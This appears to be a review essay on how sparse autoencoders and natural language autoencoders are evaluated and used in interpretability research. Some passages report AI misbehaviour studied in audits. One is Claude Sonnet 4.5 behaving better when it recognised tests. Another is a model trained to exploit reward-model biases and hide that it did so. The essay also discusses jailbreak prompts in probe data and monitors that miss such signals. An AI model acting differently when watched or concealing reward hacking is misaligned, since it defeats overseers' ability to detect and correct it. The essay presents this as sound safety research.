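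| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | – |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | – |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
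| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

With ten deletions, the standard setting in the audit, the smallest reliable difference in TPP was larger than the average TPP score. At that setting, TPP had no relation to MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with the F1 score for latents' firing.

SCR had a higher correlation with MCC, 0.65 at its standard setting. Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose latents matched the 4,096 most common features exactly, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When 50 or more latents were deleted, better dictionaries tended to score lower. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only a latent or two for the unwanted feature. Deleting ten latents then removes at least eight other features, and deleting 500 removes hundreds, some of which the probe may need.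 A worse dictionary that spreads each feature over many latents would lose less with each deletion. SCR's correlation with MCC also depended on the data, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 on altered versions of the synthetic model, although each of those tests included only five trained autoencoders.

Sparse probing was the benchmark that best tracked recovery of the known features. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was 0.87 on tasks that combined several features the dictionary had room for. On features too rare for the dictionary to hold, the correlation was close to zero or negative, as it should be for a test that responds to recovery. However, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy using 16 latents, even though the autoencoders' MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Because of this ceiling, the test can distinguish poor dictionaries from decent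 ones but not decent ones from excellent ones.

For the third check, Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and tested them at regular intervals during training. Scores for probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL rose as training went on. SCR at its standard setting fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, and TPP fell for all four when the test deleted 50 or more latents. Together with the results on synthetic data, these declines support Chanin's advice to stop using both SCR and TPP. They don't prove on their own that the tests are bad, since training could make absorption worse while reconstruction improves.

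Finally, Chanin tested whether the benchmarks can distinguish similar designs, which they must do to measure small improvements. Chanin used three seeds to train each of four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation. Four were basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of probing with one or five latents. Even for that version of probing, the choice of variant accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. With 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed.

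A developer can't tell whether the variants are equally good at recovery or the test is too insensitive to separate them. The scores agreed moderately with one another when the autoencoders were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was 0.08 for the four similar variants.

### Which scores carry information

Probing on many datasets has the best supporting evidence. It gives nearly the same result on every run, and its synthetic version tracked recovery. It measures whether a few latents fire for labelled concepts. RAVEL is a useful complement because its score drops sharply when the directions are wrong. However, nobody has checked it against known features, and it is informative only where full training gives a score well above 0.5. Automated interpretation can reveal latents that fire on no describable pattern, but it can't show that a describable latent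 represents something the network learned.

None of these scores measures completeness. Automated interpretation samples existing latents, so it can't detect a feature that has no latent. Probing and RAVEL test a short list of concepts such as languages, professions and countries. These are common in text, and autoencoders learn common features first, so a dictionary could do well on every test and still lack most of the rarer features. The synthetic results don't measure completeness either, because MCC in that benchmark covers only as many features as the dictionary has latents.

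Korznikov and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for anyone who uses benchmark scores to claim that a new design learns meaningful features. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new design, run every test on all four, repeat with several seeds if possible, and report the gap on each test separately. The evidence above suggests some additions:

- Test the design first on synthetic data, and report the share of all true features recovered as well as the average match.
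- Use the probing suite with 113 datasets, and leave out SCR and TPP.
- Include a shuffled decoder and an edit that does nothing, neither of which requires any training.
- Ignore differences smaller than the test's own noise. With 200 latents, the number in Korznikov and colleagues' interpretation test, the noise in Chanin's runs implies a threshold of about 0.04, more than the gap between 0.87 and 0.90.
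- Compare designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, as Karvonen and colleagues advise, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity.
- Report how many latents recur when training starts from another seed.

The compute required is modest for a research group. One autoencoder on the synthetic benchmark took Chanin 20–30 minutes on a single GPU. Each frozen baseline took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours, the same as a fully trained autoencoder, so adding all three roughly quadruples the training compute for a design tested at one setting.

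## What recovery is worth in applications

An autoencoder that recovers only some of a network's features may still be good enough for a particular job. How much recovery a job requires depends on what the user already knows and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Use | What has to be right | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known property | A few latents fire when the property is present, including in new settings | Decoder directions, and all other latents |
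| Steering | One direction pushes the output the right way | When the latent fires, and all other latents |
| Removing knowledge | The dictionary has every latent that carries the knowledge, and these carry little else | Latents for unrelated subjects |
| Finding unknown properties | Some latents point to something true | Many latents, if the user checks each proposal |
| Showing that something is absent | Nearly every feature has a latent that fires whenever the feature is present | Almost nothing |

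### Detecting a known property

Someone who wants to detect a known property usually has labelled examples and can train a probe directly on the activations. An autoencoder's latents contain no information that the activations lack. A probe trained on the latents could still work better, because one that combines only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn spurious patterns in the training data.

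Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation on the last token of each text. They built the autoencoder probes as in SAEBench's sparse probing test, with 16 or 128 latents. They also applied five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, to the raw activations. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

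With so many probes to choose from, some autoencoder probe will win on any given task by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having autoencoder probes available made the average result slightly worse.

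Four harder conditions should have favoured the latents:

- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- class imbalance, with positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- distribution shift, with eight tasks tested on altered texts, such as translations

Validation data would have been misleading under label noise and distribution shift, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression in those settings. On average, the latents gave no advantage in any of the four conditions.

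A latent used as a probe can fail under distribution shift. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64 because it never fired on the French phrase. If the network represents the English phrase separately, this latent may match that feature well, but it is still a poor detector of references to living rooms in any language.

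Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks on which the autoencoder probes did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a standard probe that also used every token to the comparison.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test closer to a real safety problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals. Others contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting its words. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless requests absent from the training data.

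An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. After this result and similar ones elsewhere, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

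Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's full reconstructions, so the probes weren't limited to a few latents. They scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so testing the autoencoder only on familiar ones would hardly have revealed the loss.

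Linear probes don't always generalise well either. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes how they fail on new combinations of known concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the example of three colours at 120 degrees, suppose a probe is trained to detect red from only two activations, red plus green at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and green plus blue at $(-1, 0)$. The difference between them is $w = (\tfrac32, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and they score $\tfrac32$ and $-\tfrac32$ along it. The new combination of red plus blue, at $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, scores exactly 0, so the probe can't determine whether red is present. A solver that is given the three directions and searches for a sparse combination correctly finds red and blue. In a similar toy case in the paper, even autoencoders trained with the true answers failed, while sparse coding succeeded. The remedy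 in that case is a better way of computing the codes than an ordinary sparse autoencoder provides.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering on the same concepts, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

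For steering, each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
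|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a few added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent whose description matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Much of the autoencoders' weakness in detection came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so even the higher score doesn't require a latent to capture more than vocabulary.

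Picking better detectors didn't improve steering at all. Linear probes were also nearly the best in the table at detection but the worst at steering. A direction can distinguish texts about baseball from other texts without making a model talk about baseball.

Developers train these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage unrelated to features. The difference between average activations is a fairer comparison for the latents because it also steers by adding a single direction. It also beat the latents, though by much less than prompting did.

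Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated test and steering with AxBench's score. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.298, which means the more interpretable autoencoder in a random pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

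The researchers then restricted the comparison to latents with a strong effect on the model's next-token predictions. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, though part of the gain may come from keeping whichever subset of latents steered best. The correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

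A weak correlation is unsurprising because the two tests measure different parts of a latent. Automated interpretation depends only on when a latent fires, whereas steering uses the decoder direction and works whether or not the latent would have fired.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reversed the negative result from AxBench. They doubted the published descriptions of the latents, so they relabelled the latents using posts from Stack Exchange forums, which users tag with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the latents that fired most selectively on posts with that tag, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting.

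The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better on the Stack Exchange tags, which suggests that the tags were easier to steer towards and that LoRA might have improved on them too. Still, the latents nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, so easier concepts don't explain the whole gain. The result shows that some latents steer well and that earlier tests often chose the wrong ones, but it doesn't show that most latents would steer well.

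### Removing a concept

Removing a concept requires more complete recovery than steering does. One good direction may be enough to make a model mention chemistry, but the model will retain information about chemistry if some of the latents that carry it remain active. If the latents for chemistry also carry information about other subjects, switching them off will worsen the model's performance on those subjects too.

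Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that latents give more precise control when one weakens them selectively instead of switching them off. For each latent, they estimated how likely each of its values is for texts about each concept. If $z$ is the latent's value and $c$ the unwanted concept, their method replaces $z$ with

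$$\tilde z = \bigl(1 - P(c \mid z)\bigr)\,z .$$

If a value of 8 comes from sports stories 90% of the time, the method cuts it to 0.8, but if a value of 3 comes from them 25% of the time, it falls only to 2.25. The method leaves very unusual values alone because there is too little data to estimate their probabilities.

The researchers measured precision as the model's loss of accuracy on the unwanted concept minus its average loss on the others. They compared the latents with the model's own coordinates across five datasets. The latents were more precise in 38 of 40 comparisons using selective weakening, but in only 19 of 40 when units were switched off.

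The difference is clearest for parts of speech. With a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of about 65,000 latents, weakening latents scored 0.30, while switching them off scored 0, meaning that it harmed the target part of speech no more than the others. The same weakening method scored 0.22 when applied to the model's own coordinates.

If each latent stood for exactly one concept, switching off the right latents would be enough to remove a concept. In a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 latents, 18% of the latents that responded most strongly to any of four parts of speech were among the strongest for all four. Selective weakening therefore partly makes up for imperfect recovery. The coordinates of the residual stream are also an easy baseline to beat, because there was little reason to expect each coordinate to carry one concept. A harder test would compare the latents with a direction learned from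 labelled examples.

Temporarily lowering a model's accuracy on a category is also easier than removing knowledge permanently. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which holding latents at fixed values was less effective than other methods at making a model unlearn facts about bioweapons. They also cite a case where ablating latents was more effective than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data was scarce. Regular expressions are a narrow, easily recognised concept, which an autoencoder is more likely to capture in a few latents.

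### Finding properties nobody listed

In all of these tests, the researcher names the concept and the autoencoder has to find it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance. For example, someone might want to know what makes readers click on a headline without having a theory to test. A probe can't help with that, because training one requires labels for a concept someone has already chosen.

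*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lays out the procedure in three steps:

1. Turn each text into a vector with an embedding model, and encode the vector with a sparse autoencoder.
2. Use a statistical model to select the latents that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model compare texts on which each selected latent fires strongly with texts on which it doesn't fire, and describe the difference as a hypothesis.

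The second step can also control for known factors. For instance, a researcher could look for qualities that predict clicks among headlines on the same topic.

Peng, Movva and colleagues report that this procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. A similar analysis used latents to study human preferences used to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability.

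Errors in the latents do less harm when generating hypotheses, because the user can test each hypothesis without relying on the latents. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines for protest and test the claim directly, so it doesn't matter that the latent missed some protest headlines. This check only protects against false discoveries, and the researcher still doesn't know how many true ones the dictionary missed.

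Simple baselines have sometimes done as well at discovery too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared latents with ordinary language models as ways to propose how one model's answers differ from those of others. The differences proposed using latents covered more of the answers than those proposed by language models when there were several models to compare, but about the same or slightly fewer when there were only two.

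Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find faults in datasets, and later found the same faults with ordinary logistic regression. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the cases where its output conflicted with the official labels turned out to be labelling errors. Using another latent, they found that AI-written texts in a dataset usually ended with a period, while human texts often ended with a space. To find this punctuation problem with logistic regression, they ran the regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at what it responded to most.

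Latents may still make such faults easier to notice. Smith and colleagues used a latent for question marks to discover that only the harmless prompts in their early data contained questions. They corrected the problem before comparing methods, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They doubt they would have caught the fault with linear probing alone, although the results of Kantamneni and colleagues suggest they could have.

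Hypothesis generation is also less demanding than recovering a network's features. The hypotheses are about headlines or chatbot answers, so a latent is useful if it tracks something real in the text, even if the embedding model doesn't use it. Auditing a model for hidden aims is closer to the method's original purpose, because its subject is the network itself.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested such an audit by training two models to pursue odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. The method first reconstructs as much of a model's activations as possible with a dictionary prepared in advance, then trains a small autoencoder on what remains. Latents in the small autoencoder fired on text that directly named the objective, and their average activation was 5 to 22 times as high on prompts that elicited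 it as on control prompts. For one of the models, the researchers also trained a full autoencoder from scratch, and its best matching latent ranked 12th.

This is encouraging, but the audit was easier than a real one would be. The researchers ranked latents by how differently each one responded to prompts that triggered the objective and prompts that didn't, and a real auditor wouldn't know which prompts were which. The models also mentioned the dessert openly, so an auditor could have found it by reading their answers. An objective that didn't show in a model's answers would be a much better test.

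### Showing that something is absent

The most demanding use is to conclude from a silent dictionary that a model does not represent some property. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial probability that it does, $c$ the chance that the dictionary has a latent for such a property, and $r$ the chance that this latent fires during the audit if the property is present. With no false alarms, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is

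$$\frac{p\,(1 - cr)}{1 - p\,cr} .$$

With the 60% coverage found for London boroughs, an empty search lowers a 50% probability to 29% if the latent always fires when the feature is present, but only to 41% if it fires half the time. To bring the probability below 5%, the product $cr$ would have to exceed about 0.947. With 95% coverage, the latent would have to fire almost every time. If $c$ and $r$ were equal, each would have to exceed about 97%.

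No result on language models comes near that level of coverage, and the "living room" latent shows how easily $r$ can fall. It would have passed any audit in English but missed every French example. An auditor can estimate $r$ for a known property by testing the latent on varied examples, but has no examples to test for a property that nobody has thought of.

### Settings that suit one use and not another

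The best width depends on the use. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference to probing, whereas Fereidouni and colleagues generally got more precise removal from dictionaries with 65,000 latents than from those with 16,000. Searching for rare properties requires much wider dictionaries, because rare concepts get a latent only when the dictionary is wide enough. But widening a dictionary tends to increase absorption, which makes general latents less reliable for flagging when a property is present.

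Probes worked best with the highest L0 available. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, raising L0 made latents detect more occurrences of their features but also fire more often when those features were absent. These false positives matter less when a human reviews an alarm's hits than when someone is trying to work out what each latent means.

Making probes more readable also worsens their performance. Probes with 128 latents beat probes with 16, but few people could keep track of 128 latents and their weights. In the harmful-intent test, the most readable probe, which had a single latent, performed worst.

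The compute needed varies just as much. Ghosh and colleagues note that researchers usually train autoencoders on hundreds of millions of tokens. A much shorter run would leave many latents that would still change with more training, but it may be good enough for finding faults in a dataset, because the user checks every finding. For a concept that is already known, generating AxBench's 144 labelled examples costs less than one cent.

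Steering can even favour a setting that harms recovery. Take a network with perpendicular features for "American city" and "New York", and suppose that the model's tendency to mention New York depends equally on both. A strong sparsity penalty encourages absorption, which gives the New York latent the direction $(v_p + v_c)/\sqrt2$, where $v_p$ stands for "American city" and $v_c$ for "New York". Adding one unit of this direction raises the tendency by

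$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 1.41,$$

while one unit of the true New York direction raises it by only 1. The absorbed latent steers 41% more strongly, but its cosine similarity with the feature is only 0.71, and the "American city" latent now fails to fire on New York. Someone who tuned the penalty for steering would choose the dictionary that misrepresents the network.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results may be a real example of this. Their autoencoders had an L0 of about 10, far below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for a smaller Gemma 2 model. Latents are likely to mix features at such a low L0, yet steering with the selected latents worked well.

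### Does poor performance mean that the features aren't real?

A sparse autoencoder could recover every feature and still lose to a linear probe, so the probing and steering results don't establish that autoencoders fail to find real features. Suppose harmful intent is the sum of 100 independent, equally important features rather than a feature itself. Even with a perfect dictionary, a probe limited to 20 of those features would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ with the full sum, while a linear probe on the activations could use all 100. Smith and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with unclean or missing latents. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise accept that even the true features might give only a mild advantage in probing.

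An autoencoder's failure also doesn't show that the network has no such features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoders made poor probes on data built entirely from known, linear features. The features were there, but the autoencoders had failed to recover them properly.

The drop of 0.048 when Smith and colleagues probed the reconstructions, however, is direct evidence that the dictionary or its encoder was inadequate for this task. The reconstructions lacked information about harmful intent that the activations contained. Neither misleading descriptions nor limiting the probe to a few latents can explain this drop.

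A latent's usefulness doesn't show that it is a real feature of the network either. Counting words detected AxBench's concepts about as well as the best latents did, but a word count is not a feature of the network. Successful steering shows that pushing along a latent's direction has the expected effect, which makes a mistaken label less likely. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it can also confirm that the label is the true one, but the absorbed New York latent would pass that test with a higher score than the correct latent.

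## How research priorities affected progress

Researchers can't compute recovery on a language model because they have no list of its true features. In 2024, research teams competed mostly on reconstruction error and L0, which they could compute without such a list. TopK and BatchTopK both appeared that year, and their developers recommended them largely because they gave lower error at the same sparsity.

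### Better scores from the same features

A sparse autoencoder design can lower reconstruction error without finding any new features. For example, an L1 penalty shrinks latent activations, and TopK removes that shrinkage. If a latent has exactly the right direction but fires at 0.8 instead of 1, the reconstruction misses 4% of the feature's squared length. TopK recovers that 4% at the same sparsity without changing the dictionary.

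Competing on reconstruction error could also lead researchers to choose the wrong dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 too low on data with 50 known features, the trained autoencoder had a lower error than one built from the features' true directions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later concluded that it had made significant tactical errors. It had wanted to know whether the method could give an interpretable account of any activation, but it learned little about this in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team could show that scaling up autoencoders didn't break them and that new designs reduced the error. But it couldn't explain what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low the error needed to be. By its own account, it learned far more from trying to use autoencoders for particular tasks.

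### The decision of March 2025

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they were making basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with hard problems, they should already do something that simpler methods could not. They found the results of their harmful-intent experiment disheartening, but wouldn't have changed course because of those results alone. Other groups had reported failures in probing, steering and unlearning. Autoencoders also had known flaws, such as absorption and missing features, and their few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts in unusual settings.

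The team expected sparse autoencoders to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour. It asked researchers to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on measuring and fixing the method's limitations. It cited Matryoshka training, which had reduced absorption, as an example of such progress. The team itself turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

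Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiment did not test whether autoencoders decompose activations completely, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. He argued that when a simple classifier beats an autoencoder, this is mainly evidence that interpretability is less necessary than people thought, whereas poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against autoencoders in particular. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts, and that good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if the method worked well.

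Part of this disagreement was about how complete an explanation needs to be. Some researchers had hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. Marks agreed that these researchers had good reason to be disappointed, but had never expected that much. Marks thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. The missing features were a serious problem for anyone who needed a complete account, regardless of the probing results.

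### The argument for proxy tasks

In December 2025 the DeepMind team turned these lessons into a general argument about how to choose research. A proxy task, in its terms, is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. The argument can be broken into premises:

1. The aim of the work is to make the arrival of very capable AI go well, and such systems may arrive soon.
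2. Near-complete reverse-engineering of networks is still far off, and the useful results so far have come from partial understanding.
3. Today's models already behave in ways that matter for safety, so researchers can study some of the relevant problems now.
4. Researchers easily fool themselves about their progress and need objective feedback.
5. A measure provides that feedback only if success on it would change one's mind about progress towards the larger goal. Reconstruction error doesn't meet this condition.

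The team concluded that researchers should choose a safety goal, find a task that measures progress towards it, and try simple methods before complicated ones. Its main example was an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering method.

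The case against focusing on reducing reconstruction error depends only on the fourth and fifth premises, which are the strongest. Both hold even if powerful AI is decades away. The second premise is more open to dispute. The team accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and should continue as one approach among several.

However, the argument against reconstruction error does not apply to measuring recovery. If the goal is a complete list of features, recovery on synthetic data is a reasonable proxy task, since a method that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a language model. The team advises holding work on toy models to a higher standard because it considers them too far from real systems, which discourages such tests. But researchers can compare a dictionary with a complete list of true features only in toy models and synthetic data.

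### Objections and replies

A commenter on the December post argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that nobody can identify their uses in advance. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse work if they had pursued only ideas they expected to be useful within ten years.

The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should ideally pursue it. But it thinks too many interpretability researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it. It still sees room for researchers to explore freely for a set period, often about two weeks, and then look for a task on which the findings help, even one chosen afterwards.

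This answers the objection only for discoveries that show some use quickly. About a year passed between the toy models of superposition and the first sparse autoencoders for language models, though the DeepMind team does allow extensions. The team also considers Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic unusually successful. By the team's description, that group explores a behaviour freely until it understands it and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, which gives the objection some support.

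*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a different objection. It distinguishes between judging research by what researchers learn about a model and judging it by how much they improve a chosen metric. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of time and resources, but when judged by the metric, it competes with methods that ignore the internals and need less of both. The projects that survive will be those that beat these methods, whether or not they produced any understanding.

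Some tasks can measure understanding directly. For example, researchers can hide a goal in a model and see whether others find it, or use a hypothesis about a model to predict the result of an experiment. Such tests mostly don't exist for measuring whether all of a language model's features have been found, because researchers can check for a goal they hid but can't check for all the features that nobody put there.

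Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers in the same way reconstruction error did. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the new approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, so it passes the test but misses strategic deception. Two SAEBench tests meant to measure practical uses of autoencoders have already shown this weakness. Chanin found that at some settings they ranked better dictionaries lower.

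Others doubt that the approach saves as much work as it seems to. *Gerard Boxo's Shortform* argues that pragmatic tools merely postpone the work of understanding a model. Training a deception probe takes little insight, but trusting it in a new setting requires knowing what it responds to. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly, and asks what pragmatic interpretability could offer instead. Supporters in the discussion replied that they don't expect any single method to solve the problem, and that many partial improvements could still greatly reduce the risk.

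### Other proposals for what to measure

Researchers who wanted to keep improving sparse autoencoders proposed priorities other than reconstruction error. Each avoids some of the problems with reconstruction error but has a weakness of its own.

| Priority | Reason to adopt it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between runs (Song and colleagues) | Researchers can measure it without knowing the true features | Every run may make the same mistake, as with absorption |
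| Better benchmarks (Karvonen and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues) | Comparisons with partly random autoencoders reveal tests that are too easy | Tests of common concepts don't reveal missing rare ones |
| Larger dictionaries (Peng and colleagues) | Theory predicts that wider dictionaries keep common features and add rarer ones | Latents may combine features if too few can be active at once |

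These proposals are compatible, and combining them would be more informative than using any one alone. For example, a wide dictionary whose rare latents recur across seeds would be better evidence of recovery than a wide dictionary alone. Smith and colleagues also suggested making autoencoders that use much less compute, even at some loss of quality. That makes sense for generating hypotheses, where users check each finding, but it would not make recovery more complete.

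### Where the effort went in 2026

Research on sparse autoencoders continued after DeepMind's decision. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, the same month its team argued for proxy tasks. The frozen baselines, Chanin's audit of the benchmarks and Peng and colleagues' recovery theorems appeared in 2026. Anthropic also kept developing the method and introduced a variant called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

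But researchers also turned to other tools. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, added more sparse autoencoders during the year, along with attention heads, the Jacobian lens and, in November, 8.6 million neurons from nine models. It also added natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic had introduced in May and which soon became a serious alternative to sparse autoencoders for auditing.

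### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the list of active latents with a paragraph of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error

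$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2 ,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbaliser learns by trial and reward, earning more when its description leads to a smaller error.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. Training both copies on these guesses was enough to explain about 30–40% of the variance in activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. An extra penalty discouraged the verbaliser's output from becoming unreadable.

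In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference made it switch to the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the edited activations didn't give it a fully coherent new plan.

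### Which recovery problems remain

NLAs avoid the problem of fixed width because a verbaliser can in principle describe anything that language can express, whereas a sparse autoencoder can represent only concepts that have a latent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this difference on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

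AI agents with an NLA could identify the motive without access to the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on similar generic text had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, and it did not reliably help the agents in any configuration. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model and so had already learned about the fictional study, but a real auditor could use the same advantage. When the agents could search the original training text that contained the study, however, simple searches worked well and the NLA added nothing.

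NLAs can still leave out important information, since the training rewards only what helps reconstruct the activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked several auditing skills through training. All of them improved at first, but the descriptions later became less likely to reveal the mathematical technique a model was using or when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. What an NLA describes also depends on the layer it is trained on. On the Haiku model, an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

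If a natural language autoencoder (NLA) leaves something out of its description of a model's activations, that is weak evidence that the activations don't contain it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether NLA descriptions revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models tested, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

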